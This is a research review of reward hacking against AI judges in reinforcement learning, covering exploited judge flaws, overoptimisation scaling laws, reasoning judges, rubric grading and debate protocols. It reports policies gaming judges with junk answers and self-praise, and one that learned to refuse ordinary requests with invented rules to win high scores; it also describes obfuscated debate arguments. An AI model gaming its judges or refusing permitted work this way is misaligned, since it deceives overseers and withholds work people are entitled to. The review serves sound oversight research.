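If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer's advantage is about 2.47. If it accepts six, each of the six has an advantage of 0.54. Most genuine attempts at a hard prompt fail, so a flawed answer that the judge accepts by mistake may be the only one it accepts. Training then reinforces that answer more than four times as strongly as it would if the judge had accepted six.

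The measured difference was smaller but still large. Early in training, the judges that the policy exploited accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted flawed answer therefore got about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Whether training favors a flawed pattern also depends on how often the judge accepts genuine answers. Suppose the judge accepts a flawed pattern 63% of the time. On hard problems that is about three times the usual acceptance rate, so training favors the pattern. On easy problems genuine answers are accepted just as often, so the pattern has no advantage on average. Lyu and colleagues tested a revised score that multiplies a pattern's propensity by its expected advantage. It identified the same winners as exposure and was slightly better at separating exploited patterns from unexploited ones, mostly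 because it gave low scores to patterns that had high exposure on easy problems but never became common.

This makes the risk hard to avoid, since a developer usually wants to train on problems the policy can't yet solve reliably. But difficulty may not explain the whole effect, because the hard and easy problems also had different mixes of sources, and the researchers didn't train on sets drawn from a single source.

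### Flaws that nobody planted

None of the three control runs showed any exploitation within 300 steps, which the exposure score explains. At the rate the untrained policy produced the patterns, even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded them fewer than ten times in a whole run, while the exploited patterns had needed at least 234 rewards. The experiment therefore shows which of several available flaws a policy will exploit first, but not how often a policy would come across such flaws by itself. It also used only one small policy and only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

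Models in training have also exploited flaws that researchers did not plant in the judge. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe an ordinary training run that collapsed into near-empty answers, which a judge with 72 billion parameters kept accepting. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a rule checked each answer to a mathematics problem, and a learned judge rechecked only the answers the rule rejected. When the researchers fine-tuned the learned judge to mark answers more accurately, the policy learned to exploit it. The policy's best version averaged 55.6 across six mathematics tests, compared with 57.3 when the judge was the same model before fine-tuning.

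Lyu and colleagues trained policies against both of these judges. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, in all three runs and the original in one. They explained the difference by the effects of fine-tuning, which had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but also more willing to accept junk. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems. The original, whose accuracy on ordinary answers was 0.933, accepted it on only 13%.

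Wang and colleagues planted a flaw in the judge, which the policy had to discover. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a half-point bonus whenever a second model detected a chosen feature, such as particular words, blessings, self-praise or a certain layout. The researchers tried four features on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations, starting as early as step 68 and as late as step 478.

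The researchers traced this variation to whether the feature tended to occur in good answers during the first 60 steps. In the run with the latest start, the odds that an answer contained the feature were about half as high for good answers as for poor ones. Training that rewards good answers makes such a feature rarer before the policy can benefit from it. In the run with the earliest start, good and poor answers were about equally likely to contain it. With only six runs, the pattern is suggestive at best, but it fits the competition that GRPO creates within a group. The policy's own ability also mattered. Layout spread most slowly after discovery and was also the hardest feature for the policy to produce on request, with a success rate of 66% compared with at least 95% for the others.

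A policy doesn't have to discover a judge's most common flaws. In Wang's experiments, the judge erred by passing fluent but wrong solutions, which a weak policy writes constantly. The half-billion-parameter policy wrote 64 answers per step. At the start, about three-quarters of them were wrong, and the judge passed 26.5% of the wrong ones, or roughly 13 per step. By about step 17, it was passing nearly half of the wrong answers. Lyu and colleagues designed their score for specific patterns, not a category this broad, but the same arithmetic may explain why exploitation began so early.

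### Scores that help before they harm

An older line of research measures the overall effect of optimising against a judge, rather than the exposure of individual flaws. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a policy could be optimised before its true quality began to fall. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard because human raters would have cost too much. They had it choose between pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised against those smaller models.

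They compared reinforcement learning with *best-of-n selection*, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the judge picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it still favors answers that the judge overrates, and a larger n makes the selection stronger. To put both methods on one scale, they measured how far the resulting distribution of answers had moved from the original:

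d = √KL

For best-of-n, they calculated the KL divergence from the starting policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4.

Two simple formulas fitted the change in the gold score, R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain.

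In an invented best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, with a gain of 1 point. With 60,000 answers, d is about 3.2 and the gain shrinks to about 0.66, even though the reward model scores the chosen answers higher than before. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

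The formula for reinforcement learning describes a gentler decline, because log d grows more slowly than d. But reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement, so the gentler decline doesn't make it the safer method. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods. The formula also fails very close to the starting point, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

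Random noise in the judge's scores can't easily explain why quality falls. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. When optimisation raises the judge's score, the expected share of the rise that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, a two-point rise in the judge's score brings one point of real improvement, and quality never falls. Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, and they attribute most of it to answers unlike those the reward model was fitted to. For example, a reward model that has learned to favor length may keep rewarding it long after extra length has stopped helping.

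They studied models of the GPT-3 generation, so their curves are a historical baseline rather than a forecast for current systems. They also cautioned that the trends might break down if a policy became able to deliberately manipulate its judge.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. It measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. A quadratic curve in d, the shape they used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation.

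Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data reduced overoptimisation, but they couldn't find a neat rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the largest KL the developer allows, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

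Moving further from the starting policy brings more improvement at first. Once K reaches about log M, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation mainly risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Extra data raises this limit slowly. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely matched the predicted dependence on M, although a formula using log M without the square root fitted almost as well in several cases. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n selection and a way of reweighting answers the model had already written. They didn't train a policy, so the rule still needs testing on reinforcement learning.

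### Scores that never help

When accuracy rises before it falls, a developer can benefit by stopping training early. Wang's experiments showed little such gain. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points at any check, which is about the size of the measurement error, while the judges accepted more and more answers. In one combination, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% over 150 steps while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2-1B as judge, the half-billion-parameter policy fell to 2% accuracy by step 150, while the judge accepted nearly every answer.

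The judge may not have caused all of the lack of progress. Wang repeated the training with correct answers as the reward. The larger policy gained about 5 percentage points, so it could have improved with a better reward. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even then, which suggests that such a short training run would have improved it little under any reward.

In one set of experiments, Wang and colleagues found that a planted bias could either reduce the improvement from training or leave the policy worse than before. Their policy scored 42.8 on a test of health answers before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 44.4 after training with a bonus for particular words, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

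A developer can't tell from the judge's score which of these is happening, because the score rises in every case. Even true accuracy can mislead if the developer measures it on the answers sampled during training. In 11 of Wang's 12 combinations, that accuracy rose at some point during training, in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang examined four of these combinations more closely after 50 steps and found that the policy had mostly become more consistent. It gave its most probable answer more often instead of sampling a worse one, but its most probable answer was correct about as often as before.

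## Whether more capable judges resist exploitation

If a judge's errors cause the damage, the obvious remedy is a judge that makes fewer errors. Developers can use a larger model, let the judge reason before it gives a verdict, or pay for one of the best models available. If better judges were enough, the problem might shrink by itself as AI models keep improving.

One account is that the speed at which a policy learns to exploit a judge depends on the gap in ability between them, so a judge far more capable than the policy catches most of the policy's mistakes. The other is that the speed depends only on the judge's own quality, whichever policy trains against it. The difference matters for overseeing very capable systems, because on the first account a judge that is safe today can become unsafe as policies get stronger, even if the judge doesn't change.

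### The gap or the judge

Replacing a weak judge with a strong one can't distinguish between the two accounts, because it both improves the judge and widens its lead over the policy. Wang therefore trained two policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, against overlapping sets of judges, making 12 combinations of policy and judge. The eight judges came from several model families and ranged from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. They marked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers or writing out any reasoning.

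Before training, Wang measured each judge's quality by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has 1. The table shows the seven judges that the smaller policy trained against. That policy solved 33% of unseen problems before training.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
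|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

To compare judges that started with different error rates, Wang calculated how much of the room for further error the policy had used up:

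depth = (false-positive rate now − rate at the start) / (1 − rate at the start)

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the false-positive rate rose from about 27% to 86%, which gives a depth of about 0.8. Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Judges with higher AUC therefore tended to be exploited less. Within each family that had judges of different sizes, the larger one also did better. But size was a poor predictor across families. The three largest judges, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers by the end.

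Two comparisons that Wang had specified in advance went against the gap account. In one, the smaller policy trained against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and the larger policy against the 7-billion-parameter one. The first judge had the bigger lead over its policy in both parameter count and skill, so under the gap account it should have resisted exploitation at least as long as the second. But it reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps, while the second took about 90. The other comparison gave the same result, with 19 steps against 37.

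Twelve combinations are still too few to settle the question. Wang's measure of the gap is the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both converted to log-odds. With only two policies, the gap and the AUC rank many of the combinations in the same order. The gap's correlation with depth was −0.30, weaker than the AUC's −0.69, but the interval for the difference reached zero. Neither measure clearly predicted how soon exploitation began.

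The experiment also provides little evidence about judges that are much weaker than the policy, the situation that worries scalable oversight researchers. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5% of the problems itself, compared with the policy's 61%. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did use a judge weaker than the policy, and exploitation came faster when the researchers weakened that judge further. Both accounts predict this. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the code for Wang's paper, ran the experiments and drafted the text, while Wang directed the model and checked the numbers.

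The best judge limited the damage, but accuracy on unseen problems barely rose in any of the 12 combinations. The larger policy did improve when Wang rewarded correct answers instead.

### Judges that reason before they score

Wang's judges gave their verdicts immediately. A judge that writes out its reasoning first is usually more accurate, because it can check an answer in stages. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also makes the judge harder to exploit when a model is trained against it.

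The researchers used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which scored answers to many kinds of request from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to predict its scores. Some of these judges learned to give only the score. Others also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores more closely. The researchers trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the resulting judges for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

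Most policies trained against judges that didn't reason eventually earned the maximum reward of 9, but their gold scores fell sharply by the end of training. This happened at every judge size from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By the researchers' standard, a small reasoning judge was far better than a non-reasoning judge more than three times its size.

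The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from one of the successful policies, which they had trained from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, justify the refusal with an invented rule, and add text that praised the refusal. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores. The researchers rewrote its instructions several times to counter the pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

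The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which an AI judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general prompts, but a second policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on them using similar tricks. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to deceive much more capable judges that it never trained against.

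### A stronger AI as the gold label

Experiments on reward hacking need a gold label that the policy can't exploit. Many get it from a stronger AI model, assuming that it will notice what fooled the weaker judge. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the policy fooled both, and the researchers would have reported a success if they had relied on the gold score alone.

One of their further tests suggests why. They trained reasoning judges of the same sizes without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained against these judges lost gold score, much as policies trained against non-reasoning judges did, so the rise in gold score depended on copying the gold judge's reasoning. A plausible explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the gold judge also picks up its weaknesses, so an output that exploits one exploits the other, though the researchers didn't test this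 directly. GPT-4.1 took no part in the training, though it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b and may share some of its weaknesses.

Gold labels therefore need to contain different errors from the judge's, which greater accuracy doesn't guarantee. Praise can't affect a program that compares final numbers, but such a program works only where those numbers exist. People can be fooled too, but anyone who read these outputs would have noticed that the policy was refusing to write the essay.

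Experiments with deliberately biased judges support the same caution. Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge and tested a policy that had learned to praise its own answers. It scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the planted bias. On Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge, the self-praising policy scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the habits it had learned happened to match the AI judge's preferences.

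### Better graders and incomplete rubrics

The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their gold label reduces this problem, because its three models come from different companies. The researchers also found that the panel's members agreed with medical and science experts about as much as experts usually agree with one another. They acknowledge that the panel could still share weaknesses with the graders under study.

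At regular checkpoints in the rubric-based training, they measured what they call the *exploitation rate*, the share of newly credited criteria for which all three panel models rejected the credit. The measure is cautious because credit counts as legitimate if even one panel model approves it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, no panel member would have credited most of the work for which the policy was newly learning to get credit. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving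 at the end.

The researchers also kept the weak grader and replaced the 7-billion-parameter policy with 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. If exploitation depended mainly on the capability gap between policy and judge, it should have worsened as the policies grew. At all three sizes, the exploitation rate in medicine began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. This is consistent with the view that the judge's quality matters most, at least over this range of sizes, but the researchers ran each configuration only once.

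The weak grader wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the answer met only part of the requirement, such as naming a drug when the criterion also asked for the dose. In another 35%, the grader credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. A stronger grader may therefore reduce these errors without eliminating any of the three types.

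A different problem remained even when the grader applied the rubric well. On the medical questions, the panel models compared answers from the policy trained with the strong grader against answers from the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics help to explain this, because about 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for checking facts or penalizing unwanted content. A policy could usually raise its score by adding another relevant-sounding statement, whether or not it was true. The evidence for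 this explanation is correlational, since the researchers didn't change the weights and train again.

Stronger grading also cut the loss in overall quality here, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But a perfect grader would still have rewarded whatever met the rubric's criteria.

### Solving the problem before reading the answer

A judge can also fail to use ability it already has. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied this with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The model had to answer without first working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low. It wrote several answers to each problem and marked them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected, and repeated the process once.

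The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Training had made the wrong answers more convincing. They looked like tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, not stray symbols or padding, and in one check they were shorter on average than before.

The size of this gap between acceptance and accuracy follows from a short calculation. The judge accepts most of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones, so:

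gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The *false-negative rate* is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Since the false-positive rate can't exceed 100%, the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. It can reach up to 80 points when the policy is right 20% of the time, but only 10 when the policy is right 90% of the time. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, it solved most problems and the gap shrank to about 9 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the policy usually fails, as in the runs by Lyu and colleagues.

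Larger and more varied judges were still fooled. Zhou gave the trained policy's wrong answers to Qwen3-14B, which accepted 77% of them, up from 57% before the training. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55%. When Zhou trained a policy against the panel itself, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. The three judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, so requiring all of them to agree gave less protection than three independent checks would have.

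A small change in procedure worked much better. When Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. When told instead to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain, it accepted 71.9%. The same model saw the policy's answer both times, and its own answers were right 97% of the time. It could solve these problems, but it didn't use that ability properly when it started from the policy's solution.

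The improvement has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose the judge works out its answer independently and accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

Working alone, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. The 71.9% under the instruction to recompute was about ten times that, so the judge can't have been working independently of the answer it was checking. When Zhou hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem, and used the resulting verdicts as the training signal, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The procedure prevented exploitation in this experiment, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

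This approach needs a problem the judge can solve and an answer it can match exactly. On programming problems, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and compared their verdicts with the results of running the code. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, solving the problem first reduced the gap between acceptance and correctness from 38 points to 23. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64. Independent solving would be least useful for overseeing a system that can do things its judge can't. It also has no obvious equivalent for essays, which have no single correct answer to match.

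### Why a judge's test score is a poor guide to training

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. Wang's results suggest that this has some value, since a judge's AUC on the policy's early answers was related to how deeply the policy exploited it. But all of those judges were models used without further training, and Wang limits the finding to such judges. Among specially trained judges, the relation does not always hold.

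Liu and colleagues compared two judges that agreed with the gold judge almost equally well. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason, but had rubrics written by the gold judge, scored 89.7, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. When policies trained against the non-reasoning judge, their scores from the gold judge fell. When policies trained against the reasoning judge, their gold scores rose, though they achieved this by deception. The agreement scores were almost no help in predicting that the two judges would reward such different behaviour.

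Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they gave judges junk answers to mathematics problems. One specially trained judge, general-verifier, performed best of all those tested on ordinary answers, but it accepted 28.5% of answers that contained only a fake explanation. Another, xVerify-3B-Ia, accepted at most about 1% of each main type of junk answer. Larger judges accepted less junk, but size did not reliably eliminate the weakness. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted none of the fake explanations, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model of the same size specialized in mathematics, accepted 37.8%.

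The xVerify judge gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, they found no sign of exploitation. They argue that written reasoning gives a bad answer more opportunity to mislead the judge. This seems to conflict with the advantage that Liu and colleagues found for reasoning judges, but the tasks were different. The xVerify judge was given the correct answer and only had to compare it with the policy's, while a judge of open-ended writing has no correct answer to compare against and so has more to work out. Together, the results suggest that reasoning helps most when it doesn't start from the answer under review.

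Test accuracy misleads partly because the answers in the test come from before training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in automatic marking, cites a judge without access to correct answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The comparison used different models rather than one model during training, so it illustrates the problem without measuring it directly. The same weakness appears outside training. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to show that safety judges reported to agree closely with people often performed near chance on outputs from adversarial attacks.

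Another reason is that accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose one judge gets 5% of answers wrong at random, while another gets only 2% wrong, always by accepting wrong answers that contain the same stock phrase. The second judge is more accurate on the test, but in training it rewards the stock phrase every time the policy uses it, while the first judge's errors mostly slow learning down. *Checking the Checkers* draws the same distinction and concludes that errors a policy can learn to trigger are the ones that lead to stalled progress or collapse.

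The direction of a judge's errors also matters. The policy learns the wrong thing when the judge accepts a wrong answer, but only misses a chance to learn when the judge rejects a correct one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an experiment that degraded an exact reward in seven ways. Across four of the degraded versions, the loss of true reward increased with the reward's errors in ranking outputs, and it increased 2.3 times as steeply when the reward was too generous as when it was too strict.

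Rule-based marking programs can be useful for training even if they wrongly reject some correct answers. The programs that Huang and colleagues tested rejected about 14% of correct answers because of differences in format, but more than 99% of the answers they accepted were right. A policy trained with one of them averaged 55.0 on six mathematics tests and showed no sign of exploitation. Huang and colleagues also used a fine-tuned judge to recheck the rejected answers. Fine-tuning raised the judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) from 0.68 to 0.73 on the difficult cases left over by the rules, but the policy still began to exploit the judge after about 450 rounds of training, and its best average was only 55.6.

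The judge was also unsafe before fine-tuning. It accepted about 24% of answers that consisted only of meaningless symbols, yet the policy in that run didn't exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy wasn't strong enough to do so. Lyu and colleagues did see a different policy exploit the same judge, so a judge with the same test score can be exploited by one policy and not by another.

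## Debate: rewarding a second AI for finding errors

More capable judges make fewer errors, but an AI trained against them can still learn to exploit the errors that remain. Debate leaves the judge unchanged and adds a second AI, which is rewarded for pointing out faults in the first AI's output that the judge might otherwise miss.

In the simplest version, one AI, usually called Alice, answers a question, and another, called Bob, criticises the answer. The judge reads both and votes several times on whether to accept the answer. If r is the share of votes for acceptance, Alice's reward is r and Bob's is 1 − r. For example, if six of eight votes are for acceptance, Alice receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Training therefore optimises both AIs against the judge, Alice to get the answer accepted and Bob to get it rejected.

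The hope is that Alice will learn to give answers that survive the best criticism Bob can find. In symbols, she looks for the answer a that achieves

max over a of [ min over c of J(a, c) ]

where J(a, c) is the judge's score for answer a after it has read criticism c. Suppose the judge, reading alone, gives a polished wrong answer 0.9 and a correct answer 0.8. Training against the judge alone favors the wrong one. If Bob's best criticism lowers the wrong answer's score to 0.3 and the correct answer's to 0.7, training favors the correct one instead.

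This works only if Bob can lower the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones. If he finds a trick that lowers every answer's score to 0.1, Alice earns the same reward whatever she writes and learns nothing.

### What the theory proves and assumes

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a more symmetrical game. Two AIs each give an answer and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks the winner. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In the simpler version above, Bob gains from a rejection even when Alice is right. The proposal depends on the claim that, in such a game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

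"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a choice of vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument instead of listing all the advantages of both places. If both sides play well, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the arguments they could have made.

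Irving and colleagues prove that debate can give the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory that grows as a polynomial of the problem's size, however long it takes. The proof assumes optimal play in a debate of polynomial length, with a suitably chosen judge that runs in polynomial time. If such a judge only checks a single AI's solution, it can handle just the problems in NP, the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

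Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can help a judge settle a question too large to check directly. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion and how many of them are in the lower half of that range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They then split that half in the same way, and keep going until a single number remains, after about 40 splits. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

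The theorem assumes the judge never gets this last step wrong, so its guarantee doesn't cover a judge whose errors a debater could exploit. It also assumes that both sides play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob has to work out the counts himself to know which half Alice miscounted.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and list several ways debate could fail in practice. Human judges may accept whatever fits their existing beliefs. Training may also go in circles if both AIs become honest, lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer need it, and then one of them starts lying again and wins. They also propose saving human time by training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts, which would turn debate into training against an AI judge. They expect this model can be less capable than the debaters, because they assume judging a debate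 is easier than taking part in one.

A small experiment in the same paper used a learned judge, a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels. It did this correctly 59.4% of the time. Two players who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both searched for their best moves by querying the judge. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images.

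Debate made a weak judge much more useful in a game where neither player could lie about a pixel. But it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, so the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, while the judge's ordinary errors were more spread out. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that players could reveal only pixels containing ink, which kept the honest player from pointing to the gaps that rule out an 8.

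### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with an example from the AI researcher Beth Barnes. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both sides know from a fast test that the number isn't prime. Alice still divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor.

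At least one of these claims must be false, but to say which, Bob would have to find a factor. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. Alice divides whichever interval Bob challenges again, and he will most likely end up disputing a true claim. He then loses, even though he knows that her argument contains an error. Arguments like Alice's are called *obfuscated arguments*. Barnes reported in 2020 that they also arose in experiments, without anyone planning them.

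*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one solution, a form of debate in which the side with the right answer can win using limited computation. As before, one side's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and the other side's is one minus that probability. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form a person could check. For a large change to a computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

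Prover-estimator debate, their newer proposal, keeps the step-by-step narrowing and changes Bob's task. Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. He gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. In the last round, human judgment settles whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice's reward for that round is

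s × (outcome − Bob's probability)

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and s is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. Earlier rounds use a similar reward, which compares Bob's previous probability for a claim with the probability implied by his new probabilities for its parts.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says its probability is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. In the older game, she would have escaped nine times out of ten, because Bob could only guess where the error was. Alice can now gain on average only if she knows something about the subclaims that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

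An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and the argument is *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 necessary steps, one wrong step ruins the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

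An honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. This minimum can be very small, and the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows with ρ^d. With five levels, ρ^d is 1,024 for the drug example and ten billion for an argument made of 100-step proofs.

If an argument is correct but unstable, Alice still loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe kind of failure, because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. Protection against a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability, but it does require Bob to have somewhat more computing power than Alice. The amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few.

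An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail, and the July 2026 revision corrects this. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists by constructing him step by step, but each step uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out the construction in practice. The proof also doesn't establish whether ordinary training would find such a Bob. Human judgment in the last round still counts as correct by definition, and the paper lists systematic human errors among the problems left to solve.

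### Early experiments

Most early experiments tested whether debate helps a judge reach better verdicts, without training any models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews them. In a common design, the judge answered questions about a long text that only the debaters could read. Debate often helped in this setting, and Khan and colleagues, for example, reported clear gains in 2024. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the text, which suggests that part of it came from the debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked.

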